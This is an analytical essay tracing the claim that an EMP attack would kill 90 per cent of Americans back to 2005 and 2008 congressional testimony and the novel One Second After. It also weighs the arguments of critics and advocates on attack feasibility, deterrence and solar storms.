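Calling missile defence the "only hope" goes further than the Commission ever did, and it contradicts the Commission's main practical conclusion, that the country could protect its critical equipment at a modest cost. The claim also depends on a system whose performance nobody can yet judge. A year after the executive order, when the Center for Strategic and International Studies held the discussion published as *Golden Dome One Year In*, defence specialists were still debating the system's merits, feasibility and scope.

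## Where did the claim that 90 per cent of Americans would die come from?

The usual source for the figure is a House hearing on 10 July 2008, when William Graham presented the EMP Commission's report on civilian infrastructure. Roscoe Bartlett, who had requested the hearing, told Graham about a novel he had read before its publication, William Forstchen's *One Second After*. In Bartlett's summary, a missile launched from a ship explodes 300 miles above Nebraska, and a year later 90 per cent of Americans are dead. New York City has 25,000 people left, and the North Carolina hill towns where the story takes place lose 80 per cent of their people. Bartlett said he understood this to be a realistic assessment of what "a really robust EMP laydown" could do.

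The House Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), records Graham's reply: "We think that is in the correct range." He added that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure in a country of 300 million people, most of whom did not produce their own food. Americans had once done so, he said, and he thought the country could probably survive as a basically rural economy with a population in the range of 30 million, 10 per cent of the population at the time.

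Graham, the Commission's chairman, was testifying on its behalf and said "we", so campaigners are right to trace the figure to him. But he supported it with a rough historical comparison, not with anything from the report he had brought. The question also concerned an extreme case. Bartlett went on to talk about a "super-EMP" weapon, which two Russian generals had told the Commission could produce 200 kV/m, four times the usual reference value for E1.

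Graham also accepted the rest of Bartlett's description. Bartlett suggested that people would have to walk everywhere unless they owned a car old enough to have a coil and distributor, and Graham answered that the Commission's test data, though limited, indicated that this was accurate. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid*, a 2019 review by Weiss and Weiss, reports that the Commission had found only minor damage to vehicles at 50 kV/m. That finding doesn't show what a field four times as strong would do. Whether vehicles still run affects the death toll, because working lorries can carry food.

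John McHugh, a New York Republican, spoke soon afterwards. He had been reading about people stuck in lifts, plane crashes and a lack of food and water, and he told the witnesses that the difference between their report and Stephen King was that bookshops shelve King under fiction.

### Older than the novel

Some journalists have written that the Commission took its warning of national ruin from *One Second After*. *Millions of Americans Could Die*, a 2019 article in The National Interest by Graham, James Woolsey and Peter Vincent Pry, calls this a "preposterous falsehood". The article is right about the order of events, since a member of the Commission had used the same percentage three years before Bartlett mentioned the book.

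The idea behind it is older still. The House Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the U.S* (2005) records Bartlett telling colleagues in July 2004 about an exchange with the physicist Lowell Wood at an earlier hearing. Wood had compared a large EMP attack to a giant time machine that would move the whole continent back a century in technology. Bartlett objected that the technology of a century ago could not support today's population. Wood replied, without emotion, that he knew, and that the population would shrink to a size that technology could support.

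Later in the 2004 hearing Bartlett guessed that the population would shrink by "a good two-thirds". Wood, by then a commissioner, answered that the continent had supported almost ten times fewer people in the late nineteenth century. He said that 70 per cent of the population had lived on farms then, compared with 3 per cent in 2004, and that the horses and mules that had pulled the machinery were gone. If electricity and diesel fuel were unavailable for long enough, he argued, the country would miss a harvest and people would starve the following winter.

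Neither man was reporting the result of a study. Graham told the same hearing that the United States could not model the complex interactions among power, fuel, transport and communications. Gordon Soper, another future commissioner, had told the House Committee on Small Business in 1999 that the consequences of exposing a continent's electronics to a pulse were "simply not calculable to any degree of certainty".

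Wood gave the percentage itself on 8 March 2005, when he stood in for Graham before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Jon Kyl. The transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security* (2005). When Kyl asked for a scenario, Wood first warned that technical experts could reasonably disagree, because with no past attack to go by, any forecast rested on two big extrapolations. Engineers had to reason from the measurements of the early 1960s to laboratory tests, and then from the damage in those tests to an entire country.

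He then described a very wide range of outcomes. At best, an attack would resemble a large blackout, with perhaps $20 billion in losses and essentially no deaths. At worst, it would destroy the American nation and "might cause the deaths of 90 percent of its people". The result would depend on the type of weapon, where and how high it exploded, and how well the country had prepared. Kyl observed that the worst case would require many things to coincide.

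Minutes later Wood gave a second estimate. He said that if the power stayed off for more than a year, the Commission put the loss of life in the tens of millions, "perhaps a great deal more". He then added that most Americans would die in that time. The United States had about 295 million people in 2005, so 90 per cent meant some 265 million deaths, while "tens of millions" could mean a tenth as many. Listeners had heard three different death tolls, and SpaceWar, reporting the hearing, wrote of "millions".

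Peter Fonash, who helped run the government's emergency communications system, gave less alarming testimony at the 2005 hearing. He said that tests on telephone switches pointed to serious disruption followed by rapid restoration. He was speaking only about telephones, which also need power to work. Still, his evidence came from two decades of tests on real equipment, and nobody had comparable evidence for the number of deaths.

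### What the Commission put in writing

The 90 per cent figure does not appear among the Commission's published conclusions, which in 2008 went no further than warning that many people might die. In a 2019 National Interest article, Graham, Woolsey and Pry collected the most alarming passages from all the reports, yet none of those passages gives a percentage. The figures of two-thirds and 90 per cent quoted in the article all come from hearings.

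The passages from the 2008 report give numbers for what deprivation does to one person. A person can die after three or four days without water. Two weeks without food leaves someone virtually incapacitated, and death typically follows after a month or two without it. The commissioners also thought that an attack could destroy most of a region's 30-day supply of perishable food. To estimate a national death toll, an analyst would also need to know how many people would go without food or water, where, and for how long.

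In July 2017 the revived Commission still avoided giving a percentage. According to the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water*, it wrote that a long blackout could kill "a large fraction of the American people". Graham, Woolsey and Pry quote another passage from its 2017 reports, which warns that an attack could threaten the survival of a majority of the population.

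Graham and his co-authors argue that commissioners' testimony is part of the Commission's official findings. They have a point, because five other commissioners attended the 2008 hearing and none of them corrected the chairman. But his oral answer to a question about a novel does not have the same standing as the 2004 report. Graham had introduced that report to Congress as the unanimous view of all nine members, who had to agree on its wording before publication and left out the 90 per cent figure.

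### Does the arithmetic work?

Graham reasoned that the United States without electricity would resemble the country before electricity, and could therefore feed about as many people as lived there then. Readers can check that limit against the census using the table, which compares the population in four census years with the 304 million people who lived in the country in 2008.

| Census year | US population | Share of 2008 population | Deaths implied |
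|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 31 million | 10% | 90% |
| 1880 | 50 million | 17% | 83% |
| 1900 | 76 million | 25% | 75% |
| 1920 | 106 million | 35% | 65% |

Graham's 30 million matches the population on the eve of the Civil War, but Wood had told the Senate that Americans would be left with what they had in the 1880s, and his time machine analogy went back only a century. Wood was also wrong that the late nineteenth-century population was almost ten times smaller. It was about a sixth of the 2004 population in 1880 and a quarter in 1900. Bartlett's guess of two-thirds was closer than Wood's correction to the recorded figure for a century earlier.

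In their 2019 article, Graham, Woolsey and Pry used two other years. They put the population at 50 million in 1882, when the first electric grid lit part of New York, and at 110 million in 1922, before electricity had reached much of the countryside. If the 2019 population of 330 million fell to those levels, 85 or 67 per cent of Americans would die. All these death tolls are appalling, but the choice of year changes them by tens of millions.

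A deeper fault in the method is that a census counts the people who lived in a country, which may be far fewer than the land could have fed. Americans in 1880 were exporting grain and still settling new farmland, and their number grew by half in the next twenty years with hardly any electric power. Nineteenth-century population figures therefore do not establish the maximum number of people who could survive without electricity.

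Some changes since then would allow more people to survive. Farmers have better crop varieties. People know that germs cause disease and that boiling water kills them, which most Americans of 1860 did not. The country grows much more grain than its people eat directly, with the rest going to livestock, fuel and export. Help might also come from abroad. Wood himself told the House Committee on Small Business about 1970s studies of recovery from a full nuclear war, in which America stayed stuck in the early twentieth century until electrical equipment began to trickle in from other countries. Graham's comparison leaves out such imports.

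Other changes would make matters worse. In 1880 most families lived near their food and had the tools, animals and skills to produce it. Their descendants live in cities that, by the Commission's estimate, hold about three days' food. High crop yields depend on fertiliser, fuel and pumped water. Millions of people need manufactured medicines to stay alive. Above all, the country had a working economy in 1880, but after a sudden loss of power it would have to build a new one while its people were starving. The number of survivors could fall below what the land might eventually support.

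Some of these corrections would raise the estimate and others would lower it, and nobody has measured them, so the comparison cannot produce a percentage. It does support the weaker claim that very many people, quite possibly most, would die if the whole country had no electricity for a year and little help arrived. How likely an EMP attack is to cause such a blackout is a separate question for engineers.

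### The search for a model

Weiss and Weiss searched congressional testimony, official reports and the scientific literature on grid failure for a better basis, and found no published model showing how anyone had arrived at 90 per cent. They could not confirm a primary source for the claim, and wrote that the Commission's chairman had given no estimate of deaths. They seem to have missed the spoken exchanges of 2005 and 2008, which are the source of the claim but include no model to support it.

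The published studies that Weiss and Weiss describe estimate how many people could lose power, not how many would die. John Kappenman of Metatech, the Commission's technical contractor, simulated a solar storm as strong as the one in 1921 and estimated that it could leave 130 million Americans without power. A report for the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that an extreme storm would put 20 to 40 million people at risk of outages lasting up to one or two years. Estimating deaths from these figures would require assumptions about water, food, evacuation and relief.

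A later set of figures, in the Washington Examiner's *Warning* (2018), puts the death toll of a one-day national blackout at 574, from the loss of electrically powered emergency medical equipment, and that of a year-long blackout at more than 200 million. At the one-day rate, a year would bring about 210,000 deaths, roughly a thousandth of the annual figure. The rate would rise, because hunger and disease would kill far more people in the third month than on the first day, but the ratio is so close to one thousand that an error in the units is also possible. Without the steps between the two numbers, a reader cannot tell whether the larger one accounts for famine or results from such an error.

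### How the qualifications disappeared

Graham at first gave a range. He was asked in an interview how many Americans would die in an Iranian EMP attack, and answered that 70 to 90 per cent of the population "would not be sustainable", according to *Letter Re*, a letter on the survivalist website SurvivalBlog. The lower figure matches the 1900 census better, but the upper one became the one people repeated. Frank Gaffney was already using nine in ten in 2009.

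The novel's readers sometimes repeated the figure without referring to the hearings. InformIT's review, *The Scariest (Disaster) Book I Have Ever Read, Part I*, recounts how the fictional population falls from 300 million to 30 million, then says that experts agree this could happen. A statement that the figure was "in the correct range" for an extreme attack had become a claim of general expert agreement.

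In May 2014 Pry extended the claim to solar storms in *Electromagnetic Pulse*, his testimony to a House subcommittee (Pry, 2014). He said that a solar super-storm like those of 1859 or 1921, or a nuclear EMP attack by terrorists or a rogue state, could kill nine in ten Americans. Bartlett's question to Graham had been about an especially powerful nuclear attack. Even Kappenman's simulation of the 1921 storm left about three in five Americans with electricity. For a blackout to kill nine in ten, it would have to spread much further than Kappenman, the campaign's own preferred expert, had calculated.

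At other times Pry included more of the claim's conditions. In a May 2015 statement to Congress, he conceded that nuclear EMP might be less likely than other threats, though he thought it by far the worst. He also reported the Commission's view that the country could prevent mass starvation if the grid recovered quickly. That summer Woolsey (2015), in *Heading Toward An EMP Catastrophe*, told senators that scientific and strategic experts held a "consensus view" of EMP as an existential threat. Ten years earlier, Wood had told the Senate that experts could reasonably disagree about how bad the effects would be.

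In 2017 the Commission's leaders also described the death toll both with and without a figure. In October, three months after the report that used the phrase "a large fraction", Graham and Pry warned a House subcommittee in a written statement that an attack could kill up to 90 per cent of Americans within a year, citing the Commission's earlier testimony. In 2018 Graham was more cautious again, telling the Washington Examiner that a year-long national blackout could kill millions and "perhaps prove fatal to most Americans".

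By then it had become hard to tell whose estimate the figure was. The National Interest article of 2019 repeats Wood's 90 per cent but leaves out the mild end of his range, in which hardly anyone dies. The bookseller Kona Stories, in its description of Pry's *Blackout Warfare*, a book on attacks against the grid, attributes the estimate to the Commission itself, though it keeps the qualifier "up to" and the condition that the blackout lasts a year. Forstchen was still using the figure in 2025, while he campaigned for the Golden Dome missile shield.

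The claim lost its context without anyone having to lie. Most speakers said "could" or "up to", and Graham had indeed agreed with Bartlett. But listeners in 2005 heard that the toll might be anywhere from almost nobody to almost everybody, and that the evidence was thin. Ten years later, readers usually saw only the upper end of that range, attributed to a commission.

### *One Second After* and its relatives

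Fiction played a part in the campaign from the start. Bartlett first telephoned Tom Clancy, because one of Clancy's thrillers contained an EMP scenario and Bartlett trusted his research. Clancy put him in touch with Wood. At the 1999 hearing Bartlett asked the witnesses to list films and programmes that mentioned EMP, so that nobody could accuse him of giving away secrets. Soper named the television film *The Day After*, the James Bond film *GoldenEye* and a recent mini-series, *Atomic Train*. Bartlett added *Amerika*, a series in which cars stop running. Soper warned the House Committee on Small Business that some of these productions took "severe liberties" with the physics.

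Forstchen, a historian at Montreat College in North Carolina, drew on the Commission's 2004 report. His hero, John Matherson, is a retired army colonel who teaches history at a nearby college. One day in May the telephones, the appliances and nearly all the cars stop working. Stranded motorists walk into the town of Black Mountain, and the townspeople have to decide whether to feed them. Patients die in a nursing home after its generator fails. Food runs short, and infections kill people with minor wounds. Matherson loses two-thirds of the college students he leads into battle against a gang of cannibals. His twelve-year-old daughter, who has type 1 diabetes, dies when the town runs out of usable insulin.

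When the army arrives after a year, Matherson learns that about 30 million Americans are still alive, and why help took so long. In the published book, missiles fired from container ships have exploded over the United States, over eastern Europe and Russia, and over Japan and South Korea. Chinese troops occupy the West Coast and Mexican troops the south-west. Bartlett had mentioned only a burst over Nebraska. The wider war affects the death toll because it removes several of the countries that might have sent food and transformers, so the toll is not an estimate of what one weapon over Nebraska would do.

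Newt Gingrich, who had written several historical novels with Forstchen, wrote a foreword, and William Sanders, a Navy captain, wrote an afterword on EMP that refers readers to the Commission's reports. The Commission's chairman had already told Congress that the story was in the correct range. Forstchen had started from the Commission's work, and the chairman offered no calculation beyond the one about 30 million farmers, yet the two sources seemed to confirm each other.

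Bartlett told the 2008 hearing that he hoped someone would publish the book because "the American people need to read it". It came out in March 2009, reached number 11 on the *New York Times* fiction list that May and stayed on the list for twelve weeks. Campaigners could therefore cite it as a bestseller by the Niagara conference that September.

Forstchen continued Matherson's story in *One Year After* (2015), *The Final Day* (2017) and *Five Years After* (2023). Another novel, *48 Hours* (2019), is about a solar storm. Warner Bros. bought a film option on the first novel but let it lapse. In 2021 MPI Original Films licensed the television rights, and J. Michael Straczynski, the creator of *Babylon 5*, was to write a pilot. By May 2025 the plan was for a cinema film directed by Scott Rogers, with Forstchen as an executive producer, and shooting was due to begin in Bulgaria that September.

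### Do vivid stories make a danger seem more likely?

Psychologists have found that adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, 0.47 per cent against 0.14. The second scenario was easier to picture, but it was less likely, since an invasion followed by a break is only one of the ways a break could happen.

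An EMP novel works in a similar way. Each added event, from the freighter to the missing insulin to the cannibals, makes the story more coherent but less probable as a forecast. Professional forecasters mistook coherence for probability, so a congressman's expertise would not necessarily protect him from the same error.

Stories can also make an event seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. When the symptoms were familiar, students who had to imagine catching the disease rated their chances of getting it higher than students who only read the description. When the symptoms were vague, the effort of imagining made the disease seem less likely.

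Both experiments measured answers given within minutes, and neither tested people who had read a whole novel. They also concern how likely an event seems, whereas the 90 per cent figure is about how bad it would be. *One Second After* begins with an attack but gives readers no reason to think one probable. Some of the book's influence on opinion may therefore come from readers picturing the disaster in detail and then, on their own, coming to expect it.

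The disease experiment also provides the best argument for writing such novels. Few people can picture a failed relay in a substation, and if dangers that are hard to imagine seem less likely than they are, a purely technical report will leave its readers too calm. Kyl opened the 2005 hearing with the 9/11 Commission's finding that the government's biggest failure had been one of imagination. Clancy had imagined a similar attack in his 1994 novel *Debt of Honor*, which ends with a pilot flying an airliner into the Capitol. Fiction sometimes affects powerful people, too. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After* had left him greatly depressed.

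The example from Clancy is weaker evidence than it seems, because thriller writers have imagined hundreds of attacks that never happened, and nobody could have known in 1994 which plot to take seriously. The defence is stronger when a novel describes the consequences of an attack than when it predicts one. Forstchen's diabetic girl, nursing home and stranded drivers illustrate realistic problems in a long blackout, and an official who had never thought about them could learn from the book. A planner can then find out how many people depend on insulin, how long pharmacies' stocks would last and which hospitals have fuel for their generators. Bartlett instead took the book's death toll, which a novelist had chosen, and asked the head of a public inquiry to confirm it.

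## What did critics say was exaggerated, and how did advocates reply?

Critics focused more on the attack scenario than on the predicted death toll. They doubted that a terrorist group or a small nuclear state could black out a continent with one missile, or that anyone able to do it would choose to.

The fullest exchange ran in 2010 in The Space Review, an online magazine about spaceflight. In *The EMP Threat: Fact, Fiction, and Response*, the physicist Yousaf Butt (2010) accepted that the grid was vulnerable but thought a nuclear attack on it unlikely. Radasky and Pry (2010) answered him point by point that July in *Rebuttal to "The EMP Threat"*. William Radasky was an engineer at Metatech, the Commission's contractor, but he and Pry were not writing on the Commission's behalf. The editor then closed the subject, so the magazine published no further answer from Butt.

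### A small or crude weapon

In 2004 the Commission warned that certain fairly low-yield weapons could cause catastrophic effects over a wide area. Nick Schwellenbach of the Project on Government Oversight attacked this claim in *The Next Fake Threat* (2005). He reported that the physicist Richard Garwin and Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, both doubted that a bomb the size of Hiroshima's could match the pulse of a thermonuclear weapon. Coyle wrote that even the American military did not know how to build one that could. When a news service asked Lowell Wood whether terrorists or hostile states could build such a bomb, he refused to answer in an unclassified setting.

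Butt estimated the effects of a small bomb. A Scud or similar missile carries about a tonne, whereas the Hiroshima bomb weighed four tonnes, so he assumed that a crude warhead light enough for such a missile would yield about one kiloton. He put the best height for detonating it at 40 kilometres. The pulse would then reach about 700 kilometres in every direction, but he expected destructive fields only within about 400 kilometres. E3 would be weak because the fireball would be small. He concluded that serious, lasting damage would probably be limited to an area the size of a state.

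Even a circle with a radius of 400 kilometres covers about 500,000 square kilometres, which is more than the area of California. Centred on Philadelphia, it would include New York, Baltimore and Washington.

Radasky and Pry objected to the one-kiloton assumption. They wrote that most analysts expected terrorists to get a bomb from Russia or a hostile state, and that Russian tactical weapons typically yield 10 to 100 kilotons. The objection is fair, since Butt's figure holds only for the crudest designs. They also argued that an attacker could explode even a small bomb higher up, which would weaken the field but cover the whole eastern United States. This argument is weaker, because gamma rays thin out with the square of the distance. Much of the pulse forms in the air at 30 kilometres, and a burst at 100 kilometres is seven times as far from that air as a burst at 40. The air directly below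 would therefore receive about a fiftieth as many rays. The field would fall by less than that, but Radasky and Pry did not say how strong it would be. They told readers to be confident that the Commission's unpublished data supported its judgement.

Pry had made a similar argument that March in reply to the journalist Sharon Weinberger, whose article "The Boogeyman Bomb" had questioned the threat and criticised the Commission. Pry (2010) began *What America Needs to Know About EMPs* by stating that one weapon exploded 400 kilometres up would project a field over the entire country. This is true of a weapon of any size, but readers cannot infer from it how much equipment would break.

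Radasky and Pry had a better argument about cascading failures. In August 2003 a power line touched some trees, and the resulting blackout shut down more than 200 power plants and affected over a seventh of the US population. A pulse that damaged equipment in many places at once would strain the grid far more than a line touching trees. However, the 2003 blackout lasted about a day for most people because little equipment had broken. Butt had allowed for outages spreading beyond the exposed area, but he expected engineers to restart those parts of the grid because little equipment there would be broken.

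The two men also raised the low-yield "Super-EMP" weapon that Bartlett had brought up in 2008. Russian experts had told the Commission that a brain drain from Russia had enabled North Korea to build one. Radasky and Pry thought North Korea's first two nuclear tests supported this, because such a weapon would be expected to have a low yield. Other observers thought, more simply, that the bombs had partly failed. If a weak test is evidence of an advanced EMP weapon, and a powerful test like the one in 2017 is also evidence of the danger, no test could count against it. By Radasky and Pry's own account, a Super-EMP weapon produces only E1, so it could not overheat large transformers as E3 might. It would have to harm them indirectly, by disabling the relays and controls that protect them.

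Some critics also overstated their case. Stewart (2010), an analyst at the private intelligence firm Stratfor, wrote that a continental attack would probably need a weapon in the megaton range, which is a reasonable view of E3 but not of E1. The National Interest's *The World Won't End* described North Korea as barely able to build a crude one-kiloton bomb. In September 2017 the country tested one that most outside analysts put at well over 100 kilotons, and that year it also flew missiles with enough range to reach the United States. Coyle still thought the EMP threat was overhyped, and told Wired that the test was worrying because of the bomb's yield, "not because of EMP" (republished by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). But critics could no longer argue that North Korea's bombs were too weak, and their argument that the country was unlikely to attack now rested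 mostly on deterrence.

### The freighter

Campaigners' favourite scenario was an attack from a ship offshore, which would not require an intercontinental missile. James Zumwalt, a Marine veteran writing in The Washington Times (2007), described a freighter 200 miles off the East Coast with a Scud missile hidden on board. He wrote that terrorist groups were already "fully capable" of such an attack.

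Stewart argued that attackers would have to obtain a nuclear weapon, which he thought extraordinarily unlikely. They would need a compact warhead that could survive a launch, and would probably have to fit it to a missile it was not designed for. They would then have to load volatile, corrosive fuel at sea and fire from an improvised launcher. He also said that the warhead must survive the heat of re-entry, but this is wrong because a weapon meant to explode in space never re-enters the atmosphere. His other points are sound. Schwellenbach questioned the Commission's claim that a Scud could be bought for $100,000. A missile expert told him that a working one would cost at least $1 million, plus the launch system.

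Radasky and Pry replied that Scuds were easy to find. More than 30 countries had them, and an American collector had once bought a live one, with a dummy warhead, for his museum. A freighter could carry enough technicians for the job and enough guards to prevent a betrayal. They wrote that early American atomic bombs had never failed and that a fuse that worked at high altitude was simple to make. They estimated a "probably greater than 90 percent" chance that the warhead would reach the correct height and explode.

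They did not show how they arrived at this figure, and it covers only the last part of the operation. It applies only if the attackers already have a working warhead that fits their missile, and Stewart and Butt thought getting one was the least likely step. The early American bombs are also a poor comparison, because aircraft carried them and they did not have to be light enough for a Scud. A Scud fired from the sea could not reach the middle of the country, so a successful attack with one would hit a coastal region. The campaign's death tolls were based on a national blackout.

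Several critics argued that terrorists with a nuclear bomb would blow up a city rather than attempt an EMP attack. Butt thought they would not risk their only weapon on an attack whose casualties depended on unpredictable secondary effects. Radasky and Pry answered that smuggling a bomb into a city was harder than it looked. Port security had improved, each step towards the target increased the chance of discovery, and one phone call from an informer could reveal the weapon. They have a point about interception, but they compared a smuggling operation full of mishaps, in which a single technician looks after the bomb as it is jolted across a beach, with a missile launch that goes almost entirely to plan. A bomb in a city would certainly kill thousands of people, while Radasky and Pry themselves conceded that the "most problematic part" of an EMP attack was whether it would do enough damage.

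### Staying anonymous

A missile fired from a ship in international waters might leave the United States unsure whom to punish. Butt replied that American satellites record the heat of rocket exhausts, and that experts can sometimes trace a bomb from its debris. He admitted that neither method was reliable, and that the exhausts of the Scud and related Iranian and North Korean missiles were probably almost identical. But he argued that a hostile government could not be sure what American analysts would find, especially if the warhead fell short and failed to explode.

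Radasky and Pry made the stronger technical arguments. They pointed out that a bomb that explodes in space leaves no debris on the ground, and that a government that doubted its own missile could buy one from someone else. They added that no large warning radar faced the Gulf of Mexico.

But their own plan for the voyage makes secrecy harder. It puts a large crew of guards and technicians on the ship and has foreign leaders direct the operation by radio. The crew would be witnesses, and an intelligence service might intercept the messages. Few governments have nuclear weapons, so American investigators would start with a short list of suspects. A president might also retaliate on evidence that would never satisfy a court. An attacker could reasonably hope to remain unidentified for some days, but would take an enormous risk by counting on never being identified.

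### Would deterrence fail?

Advocates had argued since Weldon's first hearing that a president might hesitate to answer an attack that killed nobody at first. The Congressional Research Service added in 2008 that if hostile states noticed this possible hesitation, they might see a new reason to acquire a bomb. Stewart called it absurd to think that the United States would not respond in kind. Al Mauroni, who worked for a defence contractor, told Farley that commanders could work out where the missile had come from and retaliate with nuclear weapons of every kind.

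Radasky and Pry gave several reasons why deterrence might still fail. One was that the United States might be unable to strike back, since Russian military writers claimed that Super-EMP weapons could disable even hardened American forces. This is hard to accept, because Graham and Pry themselves told Congress in 2017 that the Defense Department had worked hard during the Cold War to ensure that its nuclear forces and their commanders could operate after an EMP attack. Missile submarines on patrol would also be under water and mostly far from the pulse.

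The campaigners were more persuasive when they argued that the United States would struggle to retaliate proportionately. An American pulse over North Korea would achieve little, because the country depends much less on electronics, and a president might hesitate to destroy Pyongyang over a blackout. But a North Korean leader would have to risk the regime's survival on that hesitation, which would fade as Americans began to die. The campaigners themselves said deaths would begin within weeks.

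Radasky and Pry's strongest reply is that a hostile state might want the ability to black out the United States, even if it never attacked, to deter Washington from intervening in a regional war. This is a plausible reason for building such a weapon, but the same state could threaten an American city with the same missile. They also suggested that a collapsing regime might attack out of revenge. Deterrence does not work well against a leader who expects to die anyway, but such a leader would have no reason to remain anonymous, so this scenario does not make an attack from a secret freighter more likely.

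Butt claimed too much about the major powers. He put the chance of a Russian or Chinese EMP attack at "virtually nil", partly because the American, Russian and Chinese economies were so closely linked and both America and China needed Russian oil. Radasky and Pry pointed out that people had said similar things about trade in Europe before the First World War. Since that exchange, the United States has banned imports of Russian oil, and little of the economic restraint Butt described remains between the two countries. The threat of nuclear retaliation still deters Russia and China, which makes an attack unlikely but not impossible.

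Butt also quoted a bipartisan commission on nuclear strategy, which said it was "divided over how imminent a threat this is". Radasky and Pry supplied the part of the passage that Butt had left out, in which the commissioners recommended reducing the country's vulnerability to EMP despite their disagreement. The same passage also supports Butt, because the commissioners wrote that an enemy who expected to escape nuclear retaliation would be calculating "mistakenly".

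### Spending a scarce warhead on uncertain damage

A government with only a few warheads would have to use one of them on an EMP attack whose results it could not predict. Butt quoted a Pentagon guide to military technologies, which accepted that a new nuclear state could carry out such an attack in principle. The guide said this was unlikely, because the state would be using a scarce weapon for a secondary effect when blast and heat were certain to do damage. Farley added that a weapon with uncertain effects was also poorly suited to retaliation, since a deterrent has to be reliably lethal.

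Patrick Disney, then a graduate student, tried to quantify the uncertainty in *Talking Warheads on EMP* (2011), a guest post on Jeffrey Lewis's arms control blog. He cited a 2007 estimate by the Baltimore consultancy Sage Policy Group for the area between Baltimore and Richmond, Virginia. He summarised it as a finding that between 5 and 70 per cent of systems would be affected, and reproduced a table with more detail.

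| Equipment | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid transformers | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Other grid equipment | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Large communications systems | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Small communications systems | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Industrial control systems | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Large electronics | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| Small electronics | 1% | 2% | 3% |

These are shares of capacity damaged in each category. The table gives no range for all systems together, and Disney's summary leaves out small electronics, of which Sage expected at most 3 per cent to be damaged. That estimate is hard to reconcile with stories in which every telephone and laptop stops working. For transformers, the high case is seven times the low one.

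Instant Access Networks, a Maryland company, had paid for the study that produced the estimate. Maryland Industrial Partnerships' *EMP-protected Microgrids Using Renewable Energy* shows that by October 2008 the company was developing small power networks protected against EMP, so it stood to gain from public concern. Campaigners and a critic drew opposite conclusions from the study. The campaigners usually quoted its largest estimated loss, $770 billion in economic output. Zumwalt used that figure in 2007, and so did DomPrep, an emergency-planning journal, which added that the EMP Commission had given the study high marks.

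Disney argued that nobody would fire a precious weapon without knowing whether it would destroy a tenth of the transformers or most of them. Radasky and Pry reversed this kind of argument, asking how certain Americans could be that their society would survive. Both are right, because they were answering different questions. Wide uncertainty about the damage makes an attack less attractive to someone who needs it to work, and so less likely, but it doesn't reassure the defender about what would happen if an attack came anyway.

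Radasky and Pry also denied that hostile states were as cautious as Butt supposed. They cited the Taliban, who lost power after sheltering the planners of the September 11 attacks, and Saddam Hussein, who lost power after defying the United States. These cases show that governments sometimes take ruinous risks, but neither government expected to be overthrown, and neither had a nuclear weapon.

Advocates relied heavily on an article in an Iranian military journal to show that Iran had an EMP attack in mind. Pry quoted it to Congress, Graham used it in a university lecture in October 2004, and Bartlett put a version on a chart in the House of Representatives. The passage they quoted described American soldiers who could not find food or fire a shot. Lewis (2005), in *Beaten With a POGO Stick*, reprinted Schwellenbach's account of the full article, which mentioned neither EMP nor nuclear weapons.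 The Iranian author was writing about computer viruses, hacking and disrupted communications, and had taken the material about the helpless soldiers from the *Washington Post*. Pry had used ellipses to join separate sentences.

This was the critics' most damaging discovery, because anyone could check it against a translation. Five years later, Radasky and Pry still wrote, without giving a source, that Iranian military writings called for an EMP attack on the United States. They did cite Iranian missile tests, including a launch from a vessel in the Caspian Sea and several flights in which the missile exploded at high altitude. Such tests might be practice for an EMP attack, but a failed missile or a test of something else could look the same.

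Advocates had written more in support of their case than critics could read at the time. Pry (2017) explains in *Political-Military Motives for Electromagnetic Pulse Attack* that he drafted the paper for the Commission's work between 2001 and 2008, but that the Commission closed before it could submit staff papers for security review. He gives the same explanation in *Foreign Views of Electromagnetic Pulse Attack* (2017), a companion paper on what other countries had written.

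Disney thought two narrower kinds of attack would be more tempting than an EMP attack on the American mainland. A state facing invasion might explode a nuclear weapon above the American forces gathering on its border to try to disable their electronics. General Norman Schwarzkopf reportedly asked for permission to do something similar to Iraq in 1991. A state might also attack satellites. Disney quoted a Pentagon study which found that one explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons, 125 to 300 kilometres up, could disable every unhardened satellite in low orbit within weeks or months. The damage would come from radiation trapped around the Earth rather than from the pulse. In both cases the attacker would have a clear military purpose that didn't depend on the collapse of a whole society, but it would still risk nuclear retaliation.

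### The sun as the likelier danger

Butt wanted the government to worry more about solar storms, which require no attacker and have already damaged power grids. The storm that blacked out Quebec in 1989 changed the Earth's magnetic field there by about 480 nanotesla per minute, while the storm of May 1921 may have reached 4,800. Butt cited an estimate that a repeat of the 1921 storm would put more than 300 very large transformers at risk, and he thought only a multi-megaton weapon could do equivalent damage through E3. He therefore recommended protecting the grid against slow currents first. Resistors fitted to transformers could cut those currents by 60 to 70 per cent at fairly low cost. He also supported the Commission's proposals to stockpile transformers and find a domestic manufacturer.

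Radasky and Pry replied that a great geomagnetic storm might produce 20 volts per kilometre on the ground, that a megaton weapon could exceed this, and that about 1 volt per kilometre was enough to cause serious trouble. They thought even a low-yield weapon could match the fields produced by the 1989 storm. They also argued that protection against E1 would cost little more once engineers were already working on the grid, but they gave no prices. If they are right about the cost, Butt's order of priorities matters much less.

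Both sides relied on analysis by Metatech, a contractor for the Commission. Butt took his estimate of the transformers at risk from Metatech's simulation of the 1921 solar storm, which Kappenman had presented at a National Academy of Sciences workshop. Butt distrusted the Commission's conclusions about nuclear EMP but accepted Metatech's alarming figures for solar storms with less scrutiny. Radasky and Pry wrote that the Academy had "independently verified" the Commission's work on these storms, but the Academy's report used Metatech's analysis, so the verification was less independent than they suggested.

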